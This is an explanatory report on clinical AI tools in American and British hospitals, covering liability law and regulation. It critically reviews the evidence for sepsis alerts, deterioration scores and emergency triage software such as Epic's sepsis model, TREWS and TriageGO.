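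Data-protection law adds a second limit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's restrictions on decisions that software makes alone, but kept tighter ones for decisions based on health data. Software alone may make a significant decision using such data only if the patient explicitly consents, or if a contract or law provides for it and there is a substantial public interest. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A radiologist who opens the scan and forms a view is clearly involved, but one who approves 200 results in a batch may not be, even though her name is on every report.

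Before a hospital uses new health software, NHS England's clinical safety standards require it to assess the hazards under the supervision of a clinician with safety training. In its 2025 guidance on software that drafts consultation notes, NHS England told clinicians to check the output and warned hospitals that they could still be liable for its errors. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, applies its ordinary professional standards to the use of AI. Doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make with it and must work within the limits of their competence.

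### Who answers when the software is wrong

Software does not change the basic test for negligence. An American patient generally must prove that the clinician gave less care than a reasonably competent professional would have given, and that this caused the injury. English courts consider whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the clinician did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. Under both tests, a doctor can reasonably rely on a well-validated tool, much as she relies on a laboratory result. Following an output that the patient's symptoms plainly contradict would be hard to defend.

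It is harder to judge a doctor who ignores a correct output. Suppose a sepsis alert fires at 2 p.m., the doctor dismisses it, and the patient gets no antibiotics until 8 p.m. and later dies. The logged alert is evidence against the doctor, but if nine in ten such alerts are false, many careful doctors would have dismissed this one too. The family would also have to prove that earlier treatment would probably have saved the patient.

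These tests give doctors a legal reason to stick to usual care when the software disagrees with it, because courts compare doctors' decisions with usual care. The incentive could reverse if following a particular tool becomes usual care.

Courts have decided few relevant cases, and the closest ones involve older software. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a family claimed that the design of a hospital's ordering system had delayed the oxygen monitoring a doctor meant to order after surgery. In 2022, a federal appeals court overturned a lower court's dismissal of the claim. It did not find the company liable, and the software was not AI, but the case shows that a doctor's involvement doesn't automatically protect the maker. FDA clearance doesn't necessarily protect the maker either. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a pacemaker part that had gone through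 the 510(k) route, which most AI devices also use.

In England, a patient injured in an NHS hospital normally claims against the trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence. The General Medical Council may still investigate the individual doctor. A patient can also sue the maker of a defective product without proving negligence, but it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

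### How errors get reported

American device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The FDA accepts periodic summaries of malfunctions for some devices, but its classification entry lists scan-triage software as ineligible, so makers must report each reportable malfunction separately. None of these duties applies to decision-support software that falls outside the definition of a device.

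British staff can report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, and NHS staff also record safety incidents in a national system. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA.

Reporting depends on somebody recognising that the software contributed to an error. A tool with 90% sensitivity will miss about 10 of every 100 ill patients even when it works as its label describes. A doctor who later finds one of those 10 may attribute the miss to a difficult case, and the manufacturer may not consider a single miss a malfunction. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how often these tools mislead people.

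### Does a human in the loop protect patients?

Supporters of human review argue that clinicians have information the software lacks. A doctor can see that a patient looks well, or learn from a relative that the patient has been confused for years. Doctors and software also make different mistakes, so using both can catch some errors that either alone would miss. And because doctors are answerable for the result, they have a reason to look carefully. On this view, a hospital can safely use an imperfect tool, which matters because so few tools have been tested in trials that measure patient outcomes.

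Critics reply that the reviewer often has too little time or information to do this, and that naming her as the decision-maker mainly determines who gets blamed. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the machine absorbs responsibility for a failure she could barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. The doctor signs the report, but the maker chose the training data and the hospital chose the alert threshold and the staffing.

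Both supporters and critics can cite the FDA. The agency excludes some software from regulation because a clinician can review it, which is the supporters' argument. But it does not exclude software used for urgent decisions, and it refused Harrison.ai's petition, for reasons similar to the critics' own.

The critics are right that making clinicians responsible for an output doesn't give them the means to check it, and HTI-5 makes the problem worse by removing disclosures while leaving clinicians' duties in place. But review can still help. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, doctors who started with the right answer usually kept it when the software was wrong, though unlike most doctors on a ward, they had committed to it beforehand. How well review works therefore has to be measured in the hospitals that use it, but neither the FDA's device classes nor the British duty to evaluate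 each exposure requires a hospital to count how often its staff catch a wrong output.

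## Do sepsis and deterioration alerts change what staff do?

Sepsis and deterioration alerts change what some staff do, but many alerts don't lead staff to act differently. In the strongest American trial of a sepsis alert, patients with sepsis got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when staff could see the alert. Several hospital groups also report fewer deaths, but these reports are harder to interpret because most of the hospitals introduced a new routine for nurses or response teams alongside the alerts.

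### From a score to a treatment

A sepsis score covers one condition, while a deterioration score covers any serious decline on a ward, such as one that leads to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Hospitals want early warning because only about 22% of patients who have a cardiac arrest in hospital survive to go home, according to DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute.

The Epic Deterioration Index comes with the electronic records that the company Epic sells to many American hospitals. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, describes how it works at 11 hospitals in New Jersey:

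1. A nurse enters a pulse or blood pressure in the record, or the laboratory returns a result.
2. Every 15 minutes, the software recalculates the patient's score from 31 items, including vital signs, blood results, nursing assessments and age.
3. The score puts the patient in a green, yellow or red band. Red starts at about 60.
4. When a patient turns red, the software notifies the phones of the rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to ward patients in trouble. It stays silent if the patient already has intensive or comfort care, or set off a similar alert in the past six hours.
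5. The team decides whether to see the patient, and then whether to order tests, start treatment or arrange a transfer to intensive care.

The tool recalculates the score every 15 minutes, but it uses the old blood pressure reading until a nurse takes a new one.

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of AI tools in live use, five of them on sepsis or deterioration. In one of these, alerts went first to nurses monitoring patients remotely rather than directly to the response team.

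### Why the first Epic sepsis model looked better than it was

Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals switched it on. An external validation at the University of Michigan, published in 2021, found that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the model's AUROC in published tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

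Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found one reason for the poor results. They checked when staff in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan first placed an order that suggested they suspected sepsis, such as for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria.

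The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before both the criteria and the first sepsis-related order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

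An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor could suspect sepsis at noon, prescribe an antibiotic at 12:10 and receive an alert at 12:20. In a conventional evaluation, that alert would count as a correct prediction if the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00.

Some of the drop may instead be because patients' records contain fewer results early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Even so, these figures are little evidence that Michigan's doctors learned much from version 1 that they didn't already suspect.

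### Version 2 of the model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, by Epic's count, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports those numbers and the first large independent test of version 2, on 227,091 visits to four health systems. For each system, the researchers picked the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

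| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before staff's first sepsis-related order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases too early for a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

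Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. It also did much better on the test where version 1 had done badly. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before staff's first sepsis-related order, version 2's AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. So version 2 can often flag a patient before staff have visibly acted, though a doctor may suspect sepsis for some time before ordering anything.

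The 60% sensitivity figure excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan met the criteria in that window. The model could therefore have given warning in about 42 of every 100 sepsis cases there (60% of the remaining 70).

The model would also have flagged many patients without sepsis. Michigan's figures cover 32,642 visits over four months, 1,345 of which involved sepsis. At the study's threshold, the model would have flagged roughly 50 patients a day, about 7 of them with sepsis. A nurse or doctor would have spent at least a few minutes on each of the other 43 or so, in a hospital that already had alerts for drug interactions and much else.

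The accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. If a doctor ordered both because of an alert, the patient became more likely to count as a true case. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch to version 2. That is reassuring, but all four systems had already been using version 1 alerts. The study was not designed to show whether patients did better.

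### Repeated alerts and alert fatigue

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so counting each patient only once understates the workload. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, they found that staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuttle and colleagues found the same problem in a preprint on three hospitals near Boston, where version 2 ran without showing its scores to staff. There were about 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they counted by prediction. AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction.

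Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours. Duke's deterioration tool, for example, has a six-hour snooze, according to DIHI. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, although it can't make the remaining ones more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues are more cautious. When they simulated muting for eight hours, AUROC fell further, to 0.53. A false alarm at 9 a.m. would have silenced a warning at 3 p.m., when the patient was becoming septic.

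The Boston result is probably too pessimistic for hospitals that, unlike these three, have retrained the model on their own patients. But the danger remains wherever staff take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well. A hospital that mutes alerts needs another way to notice when a patient gets worse after staff have dismissed an alert.

Alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less as alerts pile up, is hard to measure, but there is some direct evidence of it from Johns Hopkins. Doctors and other prescribers there were less likely to assess a sepsis alert promptly if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

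### A randomised trial in Cleveland

Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised trial of Epic's first sepsis model, which MetroHealth ran in its emergency department between August and December 2019. The software scored every patient, but staff saw the alerts for only one group. For the other group, the software just recorded when an alert would have appeared.

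The final analysis covered 598 patients with sepsis. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours for the 285 whose alerts were visible and 3.0 hours for the other 313. Over the next 28 days, the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other group.

This is good evidence that the alert arrangement changed treatment. Patients were randomly assigned to have their alerts shown to staff or not, and Taj and colleagues rated the trial at low risk of bias. The trial tested the same model that did so badly at Michigan. The setting may partly explain the different results, because sepsis that starts outside hospital seems to be easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward.

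The other likely explanation is that the system automatically messaged a pharmacist as well as flagging the alert to the doctor. A doctor who suspects sepsis may still take an hour to write the prescription, and a call from the pharmacist can shorten that delay even if the doctor learns nothing new. So an alert that mostly repeats a doctor's suspicion can still be useful, even though it is a poor prediction.

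Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Contagion that a validation study measures how well the model performs, while his trial measured whether doctors did better with it. He is right that a model can perform well without helping doctors do better. But his results come from one emergency department, and because they cover only patients with sepsis, they don't show how many people without it received unnecessary antibiotics.

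### How doctors responded at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis tool that Johns Hopkins introduced at five hospitals from 2018. It puts an icon beside the name of each patient it flags. A doctor or other prescriber can open the icon, see why the patient was flagged and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. The hospital wouldn't get that record from a pop-up that the prescriber closes with one click.

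Over two years TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 visits, or about 7%. Prescribers recorded a judgement on 89% of the flagged patients, and on 73% within three hours, which is a very high response rate for an alert icon that doesn't interrupt anyone. They confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the patients they assessed.

Prescribers were probably wrong to dismiss some of the alerts. Among assessed patients whom researchers later classed as having sepsis, prescribers had dismissed 29% of the alerts. Not all of these dismissals were wrong at the time, because sepsis can develop hours later. Prescribers were more likely to dismiss an alert in the evening or at night, and when the patient lacked typical symptoms. The latter is a problem for the tool's designers, because a doctor might miss sepsis in these patients without an alert.

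After adjustment for other differences, patients whose alerts a prescriber promptly confirmed got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than patients whose alerts nobody confirmed in time. Taj and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis and found that confirmation within three hours was associated with a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

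Every patient in that analysis had an alert, so the results compare prompt responses with slow ones and don't show that TREWS saved 18.7% of the patients who would otherwise have died. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the case is straightforward or the department is well staffed, and either could improve the patient's chances without the software. Alerts for severely ill patients, whose symptoms can have several causes, were also more likely to be dismissed, which would make the unconfirmed group look worse. The researchers adjusted for severity, but Taj and colleagues still rated the risk of bias as serious. Johns Hopkins has a financial interest in TREWS through the company that licenses it.

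### COMPOSER and its language model

The University of California San Diego uses a sepsis tool called COMPOSER in two emergency departments. The tool alerts the patient's nurse, who chooses from a set of responses and can escalate to a doctor. It is designed not to score patients who differ too much from those in its training data. Nurses got an average of 1.65 alerts a month, so alert fatigue was unlikely to be much of a problem.

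After COMPOSER was introduced, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast without it. The forecast accounted for the season, existing trends and how ill the patients were. There was no comparison hospital, so other improvements in sepsis care could have contributed. Taj and colleagues point out that patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse had responded that she would notify the doctor immediately. This is consistent with the benefit depending on what the nurse did, although nurses probably chose that response for the clearest cases.

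In August 2024 the hospitals added a large language model that reads clinical notes when COMPOSER is uncertain. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the periods before and after. The share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

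The abstract presents fewer rejections as a sign that the tool became more useful. That may be true, but notes often contain the doctor's own suspicions, and the model may just be repeating them. This would be a subtler form of the problem that Kamran and colleagues found with antibiotic orders.

There were 2,539 alerts in the 20 months before the change and 1,978 in the 8 months after it, so the monthly average almost doubled, from about 127 to 247. If those counts are complete, clinicians rejected more alerts each month after the change, even though they rejected a smaller share of them.

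### Deterioration alerts and response teams

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses software to calculate a risk score every hour for each patient outside intensive care. Specially trained nurses, working remotely, review the records of patients above the threshold and contact the hospital's rapid response team about those who worry them. The ward then gets a call from a colleague who has already read the chart, which is harder to ignore than an on-screen alert.

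Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the programme as it spread across 19 hospitals. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient crossed the alert threshold at a hospital running the programme with 28,462 such stays at hospitals that had not yet started it. After adjustment, patients in the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days, which is about 3 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients.

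The staggered rollout provides stronger evidence than a plain before-and-after study, because it allows a comparison between hospitals that had the programme and those still waiting for it. But the starting dates were not random, and Taj and colleagues note that hospitals that started early may have had better-staffed response teams.

The New Jersey hospitals that Pennic describes belong to RWJBarnabas Health, and they do not use a remote nurse. During a pilot, staff adjusted the alerts, which were firing too easily, and decided to send them to the response team instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. The results appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in July 2026. The share of high-risk patients' stays in which the response team was activated rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths among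 those patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The alert very likely brought the team to more bedsides, since that was its direct purpose, but how many deaths it prevented is much less clear. For every 100 high-risk stays, there were about 12 more activations and 4.5 fewer deaths. If the extra activations explained the whole fall in deaths, it took fewer than three of them to prevent each death, which seems implausibly few.

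Differences between the patients explain some of the fall in deaths. The odds of death fell by 24% when calculated from the raw figures, but the published reduction, after adjustment, is 18%, so patients in the later period were probably a little less ill to begin with. The health system was also still moving hospitals onto Epic's records during 2024, which may have changed care in other ways. A comparison of two periods can't prove the value of early bedside care, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. RWJBarnabas's own researchers are more careful, crediting staff training and greater awareness as well as the alerts, and the senior author attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

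*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study of 9,938 patients at Stanford, used the same Epic index with a different routine, in which an alert prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to work out a plan together. The researchers used regression discontinuity, which compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only the first sets off alerts, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. The study reports a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had at least one of a response-team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

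Stanford counted fewer response-team calls as a success, while RWJBarnabas presented more calls as the reason its patients did better. Both can make sense, because an alert that gets the ward's own staff to act early may remove the need for the team. But this also makes Stanford's result harder to interpret, because a nurse had less reason to call the team if the patient's doctor was already at the bedside, whether or not the patient was getting better.

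There is one large randomised trial of a deterioration score in the United States, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. The score was based on nurses' own records. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

The relative difference, about 42%, is surprisingly large for a warning system. The trial randomised whole units, so part of the gap could reflect differences between their patients. But the trial is still the best evidence that such a system can save lives. It also shows that relying on clinicians' judgement isn't always a flaw. If a nurse's records reflect her worry and the software alerts a doctor who would not otherwise have heard about it, the patient may benefit even though the nurse noticed first.

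### What British hospitals use instead

British hospitals mainly rely on a much simpler score, the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians published the current version, NEWS2, in 2017, and it is the NHS standard for acutely ill adults in England. A nurse gives 0 to 3 points each for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, and adds 2 points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen.

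Suppose the feverish, confused 70-year-old from the first section had gone to a British hospital. She would score 3 points for new confusion, 2 for a pulse of 115, 2 for a breathing rate of 22 and 1 for a temperature of 38.5°C, a total of 8 even if her blood pressure and oxygen were normal. A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency assessment by staff with critical-care skills. NICE's sepsis guidance uses the same scale and recommends that someone with suspected sepsis and a score of 7 or more should normally get antibiotics within an hour.

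Many hospitals now record these measurements on tablets that add up the points. This isn't AI, because experts set the points in advance. Some NHS trusts may also use machine-learned scores, but there is no national count. NEWS2 is still the score that national guidance uses to decide how staff should respond.

This simple score constrains staff more than most American AI alerts do in one respect, because it comes with a national expectation of who should see the patient and how quickly. A British doctor can decide that a score of 8 has a harmless explanation, but will normally have to see the patient first.

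### The score or the team?

The staff who respond to alerts probably account for most of the benefit, although they need some kind of score to know which patients to check. One reason to think so is that accuracy and benefit aren't closely related. Epic's first model predicted sepsis poorly at Michigan but sped up treatment in Cleveland, where a pharmacist also got the alert. Its second model is far more accurate, but no large trial has shown that it reduces deaths.

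The most direct comparison comes from a Thai emergency department that used either a machine-learned sepsis alert or a conventional rule-based one, depending on the shift. With the machine-learned alert, 68.4% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% with the rule-based alert. The median wait was only 4 minutes shorter, at 46 minutes instead of 50. The review by Taj and colleagues found no American or British trial of this kind.

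Cleveland's patients gained about 42 minutes from a visible alert and a pharmacist's message, compared with neither. The two hospitals are too different to compare their figures directly, and the Thai department was already fast, which left less room for improvement. Still, the results suggest that getting staff's attention matters more than using the most sophisticated method to decide when to alert them.

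Response teams can't visit every patient, so they need a score to choose whom to see. At Kaiser, about 8% of the stays that the software monitored crossed the threshold. A better score would send the team to more of the patients who need it. A comparison with no alert can't show whether machine learning identifies these patients well enough to justify replacing something like NEWS2.

The Johns Hopkins figures give a rough ceiling on how often a sepsis alert sets treatment in motion. Prescribers confirmed sepsis after an alert in 10,644 of 469,419 visits, or 2.3%. They would have recognised many of those cases anyway, so the share of visits in which TREWS led to sepsis treatment that would not otherwise have happened must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Among the patients it flagged, the share can't be much above a third. (A dismissed alert might still have prompted an extra blood test,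 which these figures don't capture.)

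## Does AI decide who is seen first in the emergency department?

In the American emergency departments with published results, a nurse still decides who is seen first. Software suggests an urgency level, and the nurse can enter a different one. TriageGO, the tool with the most evidence from live use, probably changed the level some patients received, but its main study did not test whether their treatment or health improved.

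### What an acuity level settles

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale with five acuity levels. The nurse works through a short series of questions:

1. Does the patient need something done immediately to stay alive, such as help with breathing? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is the patient at high risk, newly confused or in severe distress? If so, the level is 2.
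3. How many kinds of resource, such as blood tests, a scan or intravenous fluids, will the patient probably need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
4. Are a level 3 patient's vital signs bad enough to justify level 2?

The feverish 70-year-old from the first section would get level 2 for her confusion alone.

The triage level determines how soon a doctor sees the patient, and often where. According to *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023), an article in ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency doctors, patients at levels 1 and 2 see someone within minutes, while those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a separate area for quick treatment. Level 3 patients wait longest and have the least predictable course. They make up 50–70% of arrivals, so the scale does little to rank most of the patients who are waiting.

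A doctor still examines the patient and chooses the tests and drugs, whatever triage level the nurse entered. But a wrong level can delay treatment by hours, and a doctor who sees the patient in the quick-treatment area may be less inclined to look for something serious.

Nurses get the level wrong fairly often. In a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals, cited in ACEP Now, Sax and colleagues judged that one patient in three had been given the wrong level. Only 66% of the patients who needed life-stabilising treatment had been given level 1 or 2. Black patients and people from poorer neighbourhoods were at particularly high risk of a wrong level. The ACEP Now article comes from an institution with an interest in the index's weaknesses, because it built an AI triage tool and began using it in place of the index in 2017.

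### How TriageGO suggests a level

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TriageGO, and the medical device company Radiometer sells it. As Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, the software uses information that the nurse collects anyway: age, sex, how the patient arrived, the main complaint, current medical problems and five vital signs. From these it estimates the probability of three outcomes:

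- critical care, which means admission to intensive care or death in hospital
- emergency surgery, which means an operation within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department's care
- admission to hospital for any reason

If a patient's probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the software suggests level 1 or 2. For everyone else, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the threshold for critical care is 10% (an invented figure). For a breathless 80-year-old with a 14% probability of critical care, the software would suggest level 1 or 2, regardless of her probability of admission. For a 25-year-old with a sore wrist, a negligible risk of critical care and a 2% probability of admission, it would suggest level 4 or 5.

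The suggestion appears within seconds, with a short plain-language explanation of what raised or lowered the patient's risk. (TriageGO is not a language model, unlike the system that researchers in Boston tested on emergency records.) The nurse then indicates whether she agrees and assigns a level herself. In the terms of the first section, the software advises her, and her decision reorders the queue.

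TriageGO also changes what the lower levels mean. Under the Emergency Severity Index, a young man with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan is level 3, because he will use two resources. If he is very likely to go home afterwards, TriageGO may suggest level 4. A hospital that starts using it should therefore expect fewer patients at level 3, even if its nurses become no better at recognising illness.

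### Results from three emergency departments

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues published the main study of TriageGO in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared 174,648 visits in the 180 days before and the 180 days after three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system adopted the tool, which they did at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. In the table below, the figures for levels 1 and 2 come from subtracting the other levels from the total.

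| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Patients at levels 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at levels 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The most encouraging result is that nurses using the software were better at recognising patients who later went to intensive care or died in hospital, according to the press article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025). The share of patients they rated as urgent fell, so they did not improve simply by rating more people as urgent.

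The rise in the share of low-acuity patients is harder to interpret. The later period had 7,840 more visits, yet the number of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell only from 22,769 to 22,721. If every extra visit had been for a minor problem, the low-acuity share would have risen to about 30%, accounting for more than half of the increase. But that wouldn't explain why the number of level 3 patients fell by almost 4,500. The software probably accounts for some of that fall, though part of the software's effect may come from the changed meaning of level 3.

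If TriageGO caused the whole shift between levels, it changed the level given to at least 11.5% of patients, and possibly more, because moves up and down cancel out in these figures. The share could also be lower, because the study had no comparison hospitals and so could not rule out other causes of the shift.

That is a serious weakness because the two consecutive 180-day periods fell in different halves of the year, so each department was comparing, say, a winter with a summer. Hospitals were also coming out of the pandemic during the rollout. *What if AI ran ER triage?* also reports that high-acuity patients moved on to critical care more than two hours sooner in the later period. Faster triage could have contributed, but that wait also depends on when an intensive care bed comes free.

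### Do nurses do better when they agree with the software?

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with TriageGO. Nurses with high agreement generally performed better than the software would have alone, while those with low agreement always performed worse. This is not evidence that nurses should agree with the software more often.

A nurse who accepted every suggestion would perform exactly as well as the software. The high-agreement nurses did better than the software, so their advantage must have come from the cases in which they disagreed with it, and telling them to agree every time would have made them perform worse.

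Skilled nurses can also agree with the software more often without being influenced by it. Suppose that two nurses classify each patient as urgent or not urgent without seeing the software's answer, that the software is right in 80% of cases, and that its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A nurse who is right in 90% of cases will agree with it in 74% (72% in which both are right and 2% in which both are wrong). A nurse who is right in 60% of cases will agree with it in only 56%.

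Taylor and colleagues, quoted in *What if AI ran ER triage?*, acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the software). The low-agreement nurses might well have done better by following it more. To find out, a hospital would have to randomise which nurses see the suggestions.

### Who paid for the evidence

Most of this evidence comes from people with a financial connection to the product. Radiometer belongs to Danaher, which also owns Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company that has funded research by the study's lead author, Andrew Taylor. Johns Hopkins and two of its researchers, Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, earn royalties from the technology. Levin and Hinson now work for Danaher, and Hinson was also an author of the 2025 study.

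Danaher also paid for Levin and colleagues' 2026 analysis, which estimates what the tool is worth to a hospital. Six of its eight authors reported jobs at Danaher companies or research funding from one. Levin and colleagues found that the three departments took in $15.4 million more revenue in the later period, as visits rose by 9.6%, but they had to estimate the costs. If most of a department's costs stay the same when more patients come, the surplus grew by $12.6 million, but if every extra visit costs as much as the average one, it grew by $0.9 million. A full department could pay up to $66.02 per visit for a tool that made it 5% faster under the first assumption, and up to $4.69 under the second.

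Even the lower figure is valid only if the software caused the improvement. After adjusting for other differences, Taylor and colleagues attributed about 16 minutes of the reduction in length of stay to TriageGO, equivalent to a 5% shorter stay. In the economic model, a full department that becomes 5% faster can see 5% more patients. Visits rose by almost twice that, so about half of the increase must have another cause, such as people returning to hospitals after the pandemic.

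The analysis helps explain why hospitals buy these tools. A department that moves patients through faster can earn more even if no patient's treatment changes.

### Predicting who will be admitted

Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, tested a model that predicts whether emergency patients will be admitted. Its predictions could give staff more time to find beds. For two months in 2024, triage nurses at six hospitals recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared the nurses' answers for 46,912 visits with the model's predictions in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*.

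The model was right in 85.4% of cases and the nurses in 81.6%. Both figures sound better than they are, because only about one patient in five was admitted, so a rule that sent everyone home would have been right about 80% of the time. The difference is clearer in patients. Per 1,000 visits, of which about 195 ended in admission, the reported rates work out roughly as follows:

| Per 1,000 visits | Nurses | Model |
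|---|---|---|
| Admissions correctly predicted | 126 | 138 |
| Admissions missed | 69 | 57 |
| Patients wrongly expected to be admitted | 116 | 90 |

The model predicted admissions somewhat better than the nurses on every measure, but its inputs included the nurse's notes and the acuity level she had just assigned, which was one of its three strongest predictors. The study compared a nurse's yes-or-no guess with a model that had her assessment and the patient's past records, so it doesn't show how well software would predict admissions without a nurse.

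That also makes it less surprising that adding the nurse's prediction to the model's didn't improve accuracy, which was 86.2% for the combination and 86.7% for the model alone at a stricter threshold. Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, presents this as a sign of the model's strength, but much of what the nurse knew was already in the model. The method of combining the predictions was also crude, since it predicted admission only if more than half of the votes were in favour. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, as the paper's description suggests, the combination could never catch a patient whom the model had missed.

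The model didn't affect anyone's care during the study, because staff did not use its predictions. Mount Sinai described live use as the next phase. Even then, the model would mainly be used to reserve beds early, which could shorten the wait for a ward but wouldn't decide who sees a doctor first. Nover and colleagues point out that when the model wrongly predicts an admission, a bed may be held for someone who goes home while another patient waits for it.

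### Observed accuracy and projected benefits

The wider research mostly measures how well models rank patients in old records. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage, but could combine the results of only four. The models in those four studies all predicted critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients. Their pooled AUROC was 0.874, and the review estimates that a similar model in a new setting would probably score between 0.80 and 0.92.

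In the same four studies, AI models scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher than conventional triage. The models ranked patients better, but part of this advantage may come from the measure itself, because a five-level scale leaves many patients tied while a model can give each of them a slightly different risk. Some of the evidence also comes from outside the US and UK. Of the 13 studies in the review's accuracy group, four used the Korean triage scale for comparison and two used the Emergency Severity Index.

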